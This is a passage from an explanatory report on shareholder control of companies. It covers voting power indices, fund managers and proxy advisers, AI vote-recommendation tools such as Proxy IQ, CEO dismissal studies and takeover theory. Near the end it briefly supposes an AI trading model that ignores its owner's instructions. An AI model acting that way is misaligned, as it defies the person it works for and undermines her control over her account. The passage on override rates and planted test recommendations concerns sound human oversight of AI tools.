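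His British data support the same conclusion. If control means a swing probability above 0.9999, the largest shareholder alone had it in about 5 percent of the 444 companies. The six largest, voting together, would have had it in 75 percent, and the ten largest in 98 percent. The top six held a majority of the votes in only 30 percent of the companies, so in the other 45 percent where they would have had control, it would have depended on the remaining shareholders splitting their votes fairly evenly.

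The Pennsylvania Railroad shows how much the result depends on assuming that the other shareholders vote independently and at random. Its 20 largest holders had 2.7 percent of the shares between them, and the known figures imply that nobody else held more than about 0.12 percent. Under that assumption, the 20 voting together would have had a degree of control of about 0.78 even if every outsider had held 0.12 percent, and almost 1 if the outsiders' holdings had been a hundredth of that size. In practice, the other shareholders threw away the proxy card or signed it over to the management's committee, and a group with 2.7 percent would have had no chance against those proxies.

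Leech (1987), in *Ownership concentration and control in large US corporations in the 1930s*, also returned to the shareholder lists that Gordon and the SEC's staff had disagreed about. A power index can help settle whether a minority stake is enough for control, because it takes the other large holders into account. But researchers must decide which families form a block before they calculate the index, so it can't show whether two founding families vote together.

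### From one company to a network

Shareholders can be companies with shareholders of their own, so a group that looks small in each company may have influence over many. In 2011 Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston traced the ownership links around 43,060 transnational corporations. They followed each owner's control through its direct holdings and those of the companies it owned, then added up the value of everything it reached. They reported that 147 closely linked companies, most of them financial institutions, held nearly 40 percent of the control over the value of all the corporations.

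*The architecture of power*, a study of the global ownership network from 2007 to 2012, describes a similar core of companies that own shares in one another. A few institutional investors dominated this core, and the financial crisis at first disrupted it.

Such totals depend on how researchers convert shares into control. An investment firm might own 5 percent of each of 1,000 companies, each worth $1 billion. If 5 percent of the votes counts as 5 percent of the control, the firm controls $50 billion. If control requires 20 percent, it controls nothing. Under the Banzhaf index, it controls nearly all of the $1 trillion if the other shareholders are tiny and vote independently. Compston (2013) cautions that inferring control from ownership is not simple, and that even half the votes is too little where the rules require a larger majority. The network studies are good evidence that the same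 few institutions own parts of many companies, but much weaker evidence that these institutions decide what the companies do.

### Shareholders don't toss coins

The main objection to all these calculations is that real shareholders have opinions, read the same news and listen to the same advisers. Leech replies that a power index describes a shareholder's position under the voting rules and does not forecast any particular vote. Leech also argues that nobody needs power to pass a proposal that plainly benefits everyone, and that the votes that matter tend to be uncertain. An example is a choice between two takeover bids where the higher one pays more of the price in shares of doubtful value. Before such a vote, an outsider has little reason to expect any given shareholder to vote one way rather than the other.

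That is a fair defence of assuming even odds, but it doesn't show that shareholders choose independently. Each shareholder may be equally likely to favour either bid, yet they may all favour the same one because they read the same analyst's report.

The proxy fight at Standard Oil of Indiana gives some idea of the size of the problem. With about 58,000 stockholders and reasonably even holdings among the rest, independent votes would have split the other shares almost equally, and Rockefeller's 14.5 percent would have had a degree of control of practically 1. In fact, the other shareholders cast roughly 4.2 million votes against Colonel Stewart and 3 million for him. If they had favoured Stewart by the same margin, Rockefeller would still have won, but only by about 150,000 votes out of nearly 8.5 million, and a slightly larger margin would have beaten him.

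So the Banzhaf index probably exaggerates the power of a large block in a crowd. The Shapley-Shubik index allows for common opinion but assumes that a crowd is as likely to be 95 percent in favour as 50 percent, which Leech also finds implausible. An assumption between the two seems more realistic. If the crowd's support averaged 50 percent across votes, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a 20 percent block would be decisive about 79 percent of the time. The Shapley-Shubik index gives 25 percent for the same block, and the Banzhaf index gives nearly 100 percent.

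Leech doubts that shareholders' power can be measured from the results of past votes, because a powerful shareholder often gets her way in private, before anything comes to a vote. He also argues that his model understates large shareholders' power, since it treats every small holder as a voter when many never vote. Neither argument deals with correlation, though widespread abstention does reduce the number of votes a block has to outweigh.

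Leech's model has two other limits. It excludes decisions in which a large shareholder takes private benefits at the others' expense, so a high index doesn't show that she can take the company's money for herself. It also covers only power that comes from votes. When Delaware's courts decided whether a minority shareholder was in control, they used to consider managerial roles, longstanding relationships, contractual rights and past patterns of deference as well, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

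### Thirty shareholders and one AI system

Correlated votes complicate studies of ordinary shareholders, but with AI systems they could be the main source of power. If a company has 100 shareholders who each hold 1 percent and vote independently, each has a degree of control of Φ(0.01/√(99 × 0.01²)), or 0.54, and a swing probability of about 0.08.

Now suppose that 30 of them ask the same AI system how to vote and always follow its advice. They form a 30 percent block alongside 70 holders of 1 percent each. The ratio is 0.30/√(70 × 0.01²), or 3.59, which gives a degree of control above 0.999. Leech worked out the same case for a single shareholder with 30 percent and found an exact swing probability of 0.99937. Each of the other 70 holders can expect to decide about one vote in 7,300.

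The share register would not change. Larner and Chevalier would both have classified the company as management-controlled, since nobody holds even 5 percent. None of the 30 has gained control, because if one voted differently, the other 29 would still vote together. Whoever determines the advice, possibly the AI provider, would hold the power, but only as long as the customers followed that advice. ExxonMobil's standing voting instructions can create a block in a similar way, except that its investors know in advance that their shares will be voted as the board recommends.

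Customers who use the same system can still vote differently. If the system asked each customer about her priorities and advised accordingly, 30 customers with different priorities could get 30 different answers.

On the other hand, the correlation needn't be close to perfect. Suppose each of the 30 follows the system on half of her votes and tosses a coin on the rest. Any two of them would then agree 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for independent voters, but the side the system recommends would win roughly 94 percent of the time.

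An investigator would therefore need voting records from many customers and from similar shareholders who don't use the system. Agreement among customers would prove little on its own, because most corporate votes are lopsided. Two people who each independently support the board 95 percent of the time will agree on about 90 percent of votes. Close votes are more informative. Customers who choose the same AI system may also have already held similar views, so the investigator would want to see whether their votes change when the advice does. If the provider updates its model between two annual meetings, and its customers shift in the same direction on the same kind of proposal while comparable shareholders don't, the system is probably influencing their votes. An experiment that gave randomly chosen shareholders opposite advice on the same contested motion would provide better evidence. Nobody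 appears to have published either kind of study.

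## Who casts the votes when someone else manages the shares?

When people own shares through mutual funds and pension plans, the firm that manages the money usually casts the votes. They have no vote of their own, unlike the 30 shareholders who took their advice from one AI system. This adds a second separation to the one Berle and Means described, because the shareholders are now often institutions voting shares bought with other people's money.

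### From saver to ballot

Suppose the 7 percent shareholder at Harrow Tools is an index fund worth $10 billion, and Harrow has 100 million shares. A saver with $10,000 in the fund owns a millionth of the fund, so she bears the gains and losses on seven of its seven million Harrow shares. When Harrow elects directors, the fund receives the proxy card.

The fund's board decides how much voting authority to give the management firm. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), the SEC treats that authority as implied if the contract grants the firm broad discretion and doesn't mention voting. Inside the firm, a stewardship team sets a voting policy and talks to companies. Many firms also pay a proxy adviser, a company that studies the proposals and recommends how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and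 Glass Lewis. Proxy advisers can also submit the votes, following their own recommendations unless the stewardship team intervenes.

In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly said that many investment managers use their proxy adviser's recommendations as default voting instructions, and pointed out that overriding any default takes effort. Daly runs the SEC division that oversees investment managers, but he was speaking for himself.

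Defaults are attractive to large fund managers because they vote on too many proposals to think for long about most of them. Vanguard, one of the largest, voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). Its rival BlackRock voted on 154,000 in 2025.

### When banks held the votes

An earlier version of this dispute concerned banks. American law has long restricted banks' ownership of shares for themselves, but their trust departments invest for customers and often vote the customers' shares. In 1968 a House subcommittee chaired by Wright Patman published figures on 49 large banks and 650 companies. At least one of the banks held 5 percent or more of the common stock in nearly a third of the companies, and at least one had a representative on the board in nearly three fifths. The subcommittee concluded that voting power was concentrating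 again, this time in a few financial institutions.

David Kotz used these figures in *Bank Control of Large Corporations in the United States* (1978). He counted a company as partly under a bank's control if the bank could vote 5 percent or more and no shareholder had 10 percent. He counted it as fully controlled if the bank could vote at least 10 percent, no other shareholder had that much, and the bank was either a leading source of the company's capital or strongly represented on its board. By these rules, banks controlled 52 of the 200 largest companies outside finance in 1969, and Kotz argued that ultimate power lay with the bankers. If Harrow's 7 percent had been in a bank's trust department, he would have counted Harrow too.

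Cheffins and Bank recount the reply, much of which came from the economist Edward Herman. Even by Kotz's count, 148 of the 200 companies were free of bank control. According to Herman, a trust department usually sold the shares when a company did badly, though it might occasionally vote against the management to show that it wasn't a "patsy". Bankers sat on boards because the executives had invited them, and they seldom interfered unless the company was in crisis and owed the bank money.

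Bank trust departments had good reasons not to intervene in the companies whose shares they held. A bank that used its customers' shares to win lending business could expect them to sue. If it tied up their money in controlling stakes, it also risked earning less than its competitors. Many trust departments had internal rules that kept their holdings below 10 percent of any class of shares.

Herman's evidence is about what the banks did, but under Means's test control belongs to whoever could choose the board. Berle said in 1968 that 15 or 20 banks could mobilise voting control over a very large part of American industry. But they would have had to combine, and each had legal and commercial reasons not to. The critics were therefore more convincing about control in practice, though their evidence doesn't prove that the banks had no power they chose not to use. The question became somewhat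 less urgent as trust departments' share of American corporate stock fell from 10.5 percent in 1969 to 3.5 percent in 1998.

### Do the largest fund managers defer too much?

Fund managers have since become far larger than the trust departments were. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500. They argued that these firms have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to the companies' managers.

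Fees give index fund managers an incentive to spend too little on voting. Suppose a fund has $1 billion in a company and charges 0.05 percent a year. If careful work on a vote raised the value of the shares by 1 percent, the savers would gain $10 million and the fund manager would collect an extra $5,000 a year. Competing funds that track the same index would get the same gain without doing the work. Fund managers also have a reason to defer to executives, because the companies are potential customers. Companies choose who runs their employees' retirement plans, and a firm that often votes against executives may worry about losing that business.

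Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon had interpreted the same passivity differently in 2013. In their view, institutions rarely start a campaign but will respond to one. An activist investor finds a badly run company and proposes a change, and the institutions decide whether the proposal is good. This arrangement needs only a few activists, and it makes the large managers' votes decisive. But activists pursue companies where they expect a large profit, so a company that is only slightly badly run may never face a proposal.

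Voting records can't easily settle this. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it considered at American companies, perhaps out of deference to management, or perhaps because it thought the proposals would cost its investors money. Comparing managers is more useful. In Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review*, which covers 21,208 resolutions at American companies over three years, the eight European firms dissented from management more often than any of the American groups, including the three giants. Large fund managers can therefore dissent more than the American ones do, though the European firms' clients may want different things.

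Treating each giant asset manager as a single block is also becoming less accurate. Vanguard divided its stewardship work between two teams in 2026, and BlackRock has a separate team for its actively managed portfolios.

### Giving the votes back

Some fund managers now let savers influence the votes on their portion of a fund's shares, a practice called pass-through voting. Almazora reports that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. Savers usually choose a voting policy from a menu rather than vote on individual proposals, and the fund votes their portion accordingly.

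| Programme, mid-2026 | Eligible assets | Assets taking part | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Investor Choice | About $4 trillion | $151 billion | 4% |
| BlackRock Voting Choice | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion | 23% |

The Vanguard figures come from Vanguard (2026) and the others from BlackRock. BlackRock's take-up is probably higher because its eligible clients include large institutions with staff to handle voting. More than half of BlackRock's index equity assets are not eligible.

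At Vanguard, 507,000 investors took part, six times as many as in 2025 but only about 2 percent of the nearly 22 million it describes as eligible. Participation was this low even though 85 percent of investors in an Ipsos survey for the company thought that asset managers should consider their preferences.

Investors who did choose a voting policy often gave their influence to someone else. Weighted by assets, 38 percent of selections were for a policy that follows the company board's recommendations, 28 percent were for the fund's own policy, and 34 percent were for policies from two proxy advisers, Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis. The choice still has some effect, because investors under 30 picked the Glass Lewis environmental and social policy more than twice as often as those aged 62 to 80. But investors were choosing an intermediary, and most selections by assets either deferred to the boards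 whose power the vote should check or returned the decision to the fund manager.

A fund manager can also limit its role in voting. In December 2026 the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that a manager and a client may agree that the manager won't vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on matters such as mergers and contested board elections. The manager must fully disclose the arrangement, and the client must give informed consent. The guidance also covers mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

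Mirror voting can give one shareholder control of a company, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose index funds have 25 percent of the votes, the founder has 38 percent and everybody else has 37 percent. The funds can join the others and outvote the founder. If the funds instead vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, only the remaining 75 percent of the votes affect the outcome. The founder's 38 percent is a majority of those, so she would win every election of directors without buying another share.

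### The rules on proxy advisers

Proxy advisers own no shares, but their recommendations can move many votes together. American regulators mostly address this influence through the fund managers who hire the advisers. A manager with voting authority must vote in the client's best interest and make a reasonable effort not to rely on materially wrong or incomplete information. A manager who hires a proxy adviser should also review how that firm handles its conflicts of interest. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in December that managers remain responsible for their votes when they use a proxy adviser (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

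The government has also scrutinized proxy advisers. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the SEC to consider making them register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it did not intend to challenge ISS on antitrust grounds. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the withdrawal was not a finding of wrongdoing. The department said that voting based on a proxy adviser's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns.

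The order raises the harder question of whether managers who follow the same proxy adviser form a "group" under securities law. Members of a group may have to add their holdings together for disclosure and give up profits on some trades. *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, casts doubt on this, because it's unclear how two investors can act in concert if neither knows how the other is voting. The same doubt would apply to two managers who happen to use the same AI system.

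### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Less than a month after the executive order, news broke that JPMorgan Chase's asset management business was replacing outside proxy advisers with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, for its American votes. In a memo quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to do this. A spokesperson said the change would be complete by the end of March 2026.

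An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) reported that the firm, which manages more than $7 trillion, would "rely solely" on the platform. That is true of outside advice, but it could give the impression that software casts the votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a more limited role, in which Proxy IQ manages the voting process, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, the people who choose the investments. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) also provide for a Proxy Committee, so on paper people sign off on the votes.

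How much judgment a vote requires depends partly on the policy the system applies. A rule to oppose directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings requires little judgment, but under a rule to oppose excessive pay, someone or something has to decide what counts as excessive.

It also depends on time. Vanguard voted on about nine proposals per American company. At that rate, 3,000 meetings would produce some 27,000 recommendations, and spending five minutes on each would take 2,250 hours, more than a year's work for one person. JPMorgan has many portfolio managers to share this work, but they have other duties, and American annual meetings are concentrated in the spring.

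Daly ended his speech by promoting such systems. He imagined one that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with a manager's stated values and recommends votes at almost no cost, with people reviewing its output. If he is right about the cost, part of Bebchuk and Hirst's argument weakens, because $5,000 in extra fees would pay for a lot of analysis. Cheaper analysis wouldn't affect the other part, which is that fund managers want to stay on good terms with companies that might become clients.

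A fund manager that keeps its proxy adviser may also end up relying on AI. Glass Lewis agreed in September 2026 to merge with Clarity AI, in a deal that would combine voting research, sustainability data and AI (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

### Which records would show who decides

An AI system that fills in shareholder ballots comes closer to control of a company than one that only picks stocks, because the ballots elect the board. A single fund manager, with a few percent of the shares, can rarely elect a board alone. The system does clerical work for the manager's staff as long as they can and do change its votes. If they approved whatever it proposed, much as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders signed whatever proxy card arrived, the system would in effect decide the votes.

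American funds have to publish their votes each year, and managers must keep voting records that the SEC can inspect, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities*. A published vote against a Harrow director doesn't show whether a portfolio manager spent an hour on the decision or approved it in a batch of 400. An investigator would need the system's original recommendation, the final vote, the name of anyone who made a change, and the time of each step.

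The obvious figure to calculate is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people change, but JPMorgan does not appear to have published one for Proxy IQ. A low rate would not necessarily show rubber-stamping. Suppose portfolio managers changed 270 of 27,000 recommendations, a rate of 1 percent. If 25,000 of the proposals were routine and all the changes fell among the other 2,000, the managers overrode the system on 13.5 percent of the votes that needed thought. A low rate could also mean that the system's recommendations match the firm's policy well.

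The firm could test its reviewers directly by planting a few recommendations that plainly contradict its own policy and holding the ballots back until it had seen whether anyone noticed. A low override rate would be reassuring if reviewers caught nearly all of these mistakes. If they caught hardly any, the system would be determining how the firm votes, whatever the guidelines provide.

As with individual shareholders, agreement between fund managers who use the same tool proves little by itself. Voting alike where their written policies differ, or making the same mistake, would be stronger evidence. Suppose a tool confuses a Harrow director with someone of the same name who was convicted of fraud, and four firms with separate stewardship teams all vote against her. Each firm has a record of a person approving the vote, but probably none of those people checked who she was.

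## Are chief executives dismissed when they do badly?

If owners have effective control of a company, its chief executive should be more likely to lose the job after poor results. Researchers can test this without first deciding how many votes amount to control.

Whether chief executives are dismissed when they do badly is an imperfect test of whether owners control a company. A family with 51 percent of the shares may choose to keep an incompetent cousin in charge for twenty years. The Pennsylvania Railroad's board, on the other hand, could have fired a bad president without asking any shareholders. A link between results and dismissals is evidence that somebody disciplines the management, but not necessarily that the owners do.

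### How researchers measure the link

Researchers usually collect thousands of company-years, note whether the chief executive left in each, and relate departures to the return on the company's shares. Suppose Harrow Tools' shares lose 20 percent in a year when its industry loses 5 percent and the whole market gains 10 percent. Harrow has done 15 points worse than its industry, and the industry has done 15 points worse than the market. A typical regression is

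chance of departure = Φ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × (company − industry) + *b*₂ × (industry − market) + *b*₃ × market + controls).

Φ turns a score into a probability, as in the degree of control, and the control variables are factors such as age and company size. If boards punish poor results, *b*₁ is negative. If they ignore what the chief executive could not influence, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are close to zero. In *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (2006), Kaplan and Minton split returns this way and found that boards had become more sensitive to performance and chief executives less secure.

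Dismissals are hard to tell from retirements. American companies must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but they don't have to give a reason, according to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025). Starbucks gave none when it replaced Laxman Narasimhan in August 2024, after 17 months in which its shares fell more than 20 percent. The next day it said in a filing that he had no disagreement with the company and that it had terminated him "without cause".

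Many researchers use rules that Robert Parrino published in 1997. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, apply them in three steps:

1. A departure is forced if the press reports that the company fired the chief executive, or that she left under pressure or over policy differences.
2. Otherwise, if she is under 60, it is forced unless she died, was ill or took another job. It is also forced if she retires with less than six months' notice.
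3. A departure that meets the second test becomes voluntary again if the press gives a convincing reason unrelated to the company's business, or if she stays on as chairman.

A chief executive who retires abruptly after three terrible years will probably count as forced out if she is 59, but as a voluntary retiree if she is 61, unless the press reports that the board pushed her out.

The research firm exechange instead scores each departure on nine signs, such as short notice, short tenure and lukewarm praise from the board, and counts a departure that scores 8 or more as forced. By this method, companies in the Russell 3000 index forced out 39.8 percent of the chief executives who left in 2025. But a poor share price is one of the nine signs, so anyone who used these scores to test whether poor performance leads to dismissal would partly be assuming the answer.

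Companies' stated reasons for chief executives' departures give a very different impression. *May CEO Exits Rise to 140* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026), which covers American companies more broadly, reports that terminations "remain rare".

### Departures that good results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen define a performance-induced departure as one that would not have happened if results had been good, whether the board or the chief executive made the decision. They therefore don't have to guess who was forced out. To estimate how common these departures are, they assume that poor results cause none of the departures at the best-performing companies, and they attribute any higher rate at other companies to performance.

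Their sample covers 2,977 American companies and 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011. When they measured share returns over three years and adjusted them for industry, 7.7 percent of chief executives left in an average year at companies in the top tenth, and 18.7 percent at companies in the bottom tenth. Some of those in the bottom tenth would have retired that year anyway, so the researchers divide the difference by the share who would otherwise have stayed:

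(0.187 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077) = 0.12.

Each year, therefore, about 12 percent of chief executives in the bottom tenth left because of poor results. The average across all companies was 4.4 percent. Since 11.7 percent left for any reason, performance accounts for about 38 percent of departures. Some chief executives in the top tenth might also have stayed if their results had been even better. A second method, which allows for this, puts the share at 55 percent.

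| Measure | What counts | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier academic studies | Forced, judged by press reports, age and notice | 13 to 21% |
| exechange, 2025 | Forced, judged by at least eight of nine signs or an open dismissal | 39.8% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, top tenth as baseline | Would not have happened with good results | 38% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, second method | Would not have happened with good results | 55% |

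The estimates in the last two rows include chief executives who left voluntarily, so they do not count only firings. They show that many departures that look voluntary are related to company performance. Departures classed as voluntary under Parrino's rules were about twice as common at the worst-performing companies as at the best.

Forced departures fall from 4.6 percent in a chief executive's second year to 1.0 percent a year after the sixteenth. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that long-serving chief executives had become entrenched, meaning they could keep the job despite poor performance. Performance-induced departures fall only from 7.0 to 5.3 percent over the same span, which weakens this standard argument for entrenchment. Much of the apparent entrenchment probably comes from Parrino's age rule, since those who have served that long tend to be over 60.

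### Fired for bad luck

The chief executive of an oil company has no influence over the world oil price, so a sensible board should compare her company's performance with that of other oil companies before deciding whether to keep her. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, found that boards do not fully do this. They classified 875 of 3,365 departures from 1993 to 2009 as forced. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability that a board forced out its chief executive. A weak stock market had a similar but smaller effect.

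*Luck and CEO Turnover*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, disputes this, arguing that the data don't support the idea that boards widely blame chief executives for bad luck. It finds that a model in which boards fully adjust for industry returns describes dismissals reasonably well. The disagreement is partly about how to specify the regression, and a larger sample would not settle that question. A board could also reasonably react to a downturn, since it might reveal weaknesses that good times had hidden.

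Who is right matters less for the question of control. A board that fires a chief executive because of the oil price has misjudged her, but it has shown that it can remove her.

### Why boards fire so few people

The economist Lucian Taylor said in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) that only about 2 percent of chief executives at Fortune 500 companies are dismissed each year. He said there was no benchmark for judging whether this was too few.

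Suppose one company has an excellent chief executive who works hard because she knows the board would replace her if she didn't. At a competitor, the chief executive chose most of the directors, and they would never remove him. Neither company has dismissed a chief executive in ten years, so we can't tell from the number of dismissals whether a board would dismiss one who did badly.

The strength of Jenter and Lewellen's approach is that it compares what happens after bad years, which helps because even a hard-working chief executive is sometimes unlucky. But Harrow's directors may know from private meetings that a bad year was not their chief executive's fault, and rightly keep her. An outsider could not tell them apart from the competitor's directors.

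Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, including the effects of pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. A chief executive who wasted $10 million would therefore lose about $32,500. Owning shares gave chief executives a much stronger incentive than either pay or the risk of dismissal, even though most held a trivial fraction of their company.

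Judging by these figures, the threat of dismissal seems weak. But the figures cover only the results and dismissals that occurred, so they may understate the threat if it kept chief executives from doing badly enough to be dismissed.

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, models a board that is unsure how able its chief executive is, learns from the company's results, and weighs the expected gain from a replacement against the cost of making one. The model matches the low number of real firings only if the average board behaves as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Such a board would keep its chief executive even if it expected a successor to be worth $150 million more to shareholders.

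Some of this cost is real, such as severance pay, but Taylor attributes most of it to entrenchment. His model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3 percent if boards stopped acting as if they faced the cost. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson, 2013) also uses a model, and estimates that the cost of switching chief executives lowers the median company's value by 4.8 percent. Most of that loss doesn't appear in company accounts because it comes from leaving the wrong person in the job.

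Taylor's estimate depends on the assumption, common in such models, that a chief executive's ability stays the same. If it did, a board would give every past year equal weight and react less to each new one as it got to know her. Jenter and Lewellen found instead that boards give results from three years ago about a third of the weight of last year's, mostly ignore anything older, and react to new results about as strongly in a chief executive's tenth year as in her second. Boards therefore act as if ability, or how well the person suits the company, keeps changing.

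Taylor also fitted his model to departures that look forced. If many apparent retirements are responses to poor results, boards are less reluctant to act than he assumed, and the implied cost should be lower than $200 million. Entrenchment may still be common, but the small number of open firings is weak evidence for it.

### Turnover in 2025 and 2026

Spencer Stuart (2026) counted 168 new chief executives at S&P 1500 companies in 2025, the most in over 15 years. Dirk Jenter, who co-wrote two of the studies above, called the turnover "clearly a sign of stress" in Fortune (2026).

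In 2024, companies with shareholder returns in the bottom quarter accounted for 42 percent of chief executive changes in the S&P 500, up from 29 percent in 2017, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2024). If returns made no difference, the figure would be 25 percent. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that boards had become stricter about performance.

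In 2025 the turnover rate in the S&P 500 was on course to reach 13 percent, up from 10 percent the year before. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025), which uses data to early October, reports a rate of 14 percent among companies in the bottom quarter by performance. Among the rest, the rate was 12 percent, up from 7 percent in 2024. These rates imply that the bottom quarter's share of changes fell to about 28 percent, so turnover was less closely tied to poor performance. One year of data may exaggerate the change, and some boards were carrying out successions that they had postponed.

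Departures then fell. In *Global CEO Turnover Index*, O'Kelley and Combe (2026) counted 101 in the first half of 2026 across major stock indices worldwide, the lowest first-half figure in their nine years of data. In the United States, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June CEO exits ease to 138* (2026) reports 920 departures in the first half, down 26 percent from a year earlier. Owners' control over American companies is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

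Some removals have little to do with results. Exits over misconduct, for example, have doubled since 2024 (Ewen 2026, *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*). Jenter and Lewellen found that, among 412 chief executives in office when a period of corporate misconduct ended, 21 percent left in each of the following years, compared with 12 percent normally. Performance seems to matter even in these cases, since misconduct made no significant difference to departures at companies with very strong returns.

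### Replacing an AI system

An owner whose AI system manages her brokerage account may change models several times a year only because AI providers keep releasing new ones. That is far more turnover than is normal for chief executives, but it is almost no evidence of whether she would remove a model that did badly.

Jenter and Lewellen's method can separate replacements caused by poor performance from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose that over three months, 60 percent of the accounts with the best returns change models, and 64 percent of those with the worst returns do. An account in the worst group then has a (0.64 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 10 percent, chance of a change because of its performance. If every account moved to the new model on its release date, both rates would be 100 percent and the formula would become zero divided by zero. It would then be impossible to tell from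 data on replacements whether owners cared about results.

An investigator would also need to know who started each change. If the provider withdraws a model because it has lost customers money, the replacement is due to poor performance, but it shows the provider's control rather than the owner's. An owner who refuses an upgrade because the old model has served her well is exercising control, but a count of replacements would miss her decision.

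The effort of switching matters too. An owner with about $1,250, the average in Robinhood's accounts for AI systems, stands to gain only $25 a year if another model earns 2 percentage points more. She may sensibly decide that this isn't worth an evening of connecting the new model, rewriting her instructions and checking its first trades. With $500,000 in the account, the expected gain is $10,000 a year. If owners of large accounts don't switch either, it is more likely that they cannot judge the models or that switching is harder than it looks.

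Taylor's approach is useful here because the real costs of switching are easier to observe than those of replacing a chief executive. An investigator could add up the fees and hours a switch takes, then find the smallest expected gain at which owners switch. If a switch costs $200 and owners don't make one until they expect to gain $5,000, something other than the cost is deterring them.

Returns alone are a poor guide to which model is better. If one model beats another by 2 percentage points a year on average, but the gap typically varies by 10 points from year to year, an owner would need about a hundred years of results to be reasonably sure the difference wasn't luck. Most models will be out of use within a few years. An owner who replaces one after a bad quarter may be making the mistake that Jenter and Kanaan attribute to boards.

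Unlike a board, which cannot try out two chief executives in the same year, she can give two models the same instructions and market data and let one of them place only simulated orders. Comparing their results removes the luck that comes from the market as a whole, though not the luck of picking particular shares. The comparison would probably reveal a model that ignores her instructions much sooner than one that picks slightly worse investments.

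## Can takeovers and activist investors take control from managers?

If a board will not dismiss a chief executive who does badly, an outsider can try to replace the board. A bidder can buy enough shares to elect new directors, or an activist investor with a small stake can persuade other shareholders to back changes. Bidders and activists have defeated managers who seemed secure, but both methods are expensive and managers can resist them.

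### The market for corporate control

The scattered shareholders Berle and Means described had little hope of organising a vote, but they could always sell their shares. The law professor Henry Manne based a reply to Berle and Means on this point in a 1965 article, reprinted in Manne (2009), *Mergers and the market for corporate control*. He argued that control of a company is a valuable asset in its own right, that people compete to buy it, and that this competition gives small shareholders "both power and protection".

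Economists then treated mergers mostly as a threat to competition between companies, according to *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney, 1999). Manne thought many mergers happened because the buyer expected to run the other company better. Bad management lowers the share price, and the further the price falls below what it could be, the more a bidder can gain by buying the votes and replacing the managers. The theory therefore depends on share prices closely reflecting the quality of management. Manne never specified what the better managers would do differently.

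Suppose Harrow Tools has 100 million shares trading at $8, and good managers would make them worth $12. A bidder offers $10 a share for 51 million of them. She pays $510 million for the shares and $20 million to lawyers and bankers, then elects a new board. If the new managers raise the value to $12 a share, her shares are worth $612 million and her profit is $82 million. The shareholders who sold to her gained $2 a share. Managers elsewhere may also work harder to keep their share price up, so the threat of a bid could protect shareholders at companies that never receive one.

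### Why shareholders may refuse a good offer

The shareholders who kept their Harrow shares gained $4 a share, while those who sold gained $2. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed should therefore refuse the $10 and wait for $12. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells, the bid fails, and the shares stay at $8.

The bidder could offer the full $12, but she would then pay exactly what the shares are worth, $612 million, and lose the $20 million she spent on the bid. Economists call this a free-rider problem because shareholders who keep their shares benefit from her work without paying for it. *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) used this argument to show that a badly run company with scattered owners is not necessarily vulnerable to a takeover.

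Grossman and Hart suggested that a company's charter could deliberately make holding out less attractive. If Harrow's charter let a successful bidder take $250 million out of the company for herself, any shares not sold to her would be worth $9.50, so shareholders would do better to accept an offer of $10. They would end up with $10 a share instead of $8, even though the rule appears to let the bidder steal from them.

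Under a milder solution in American law, a bidder who wins a majority can often force the remaining shareholders to sell at the price she paid the others, so they gain nothing by waiting. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyse a way to overcome the free-rider problem that closely resembles American takeover practice.

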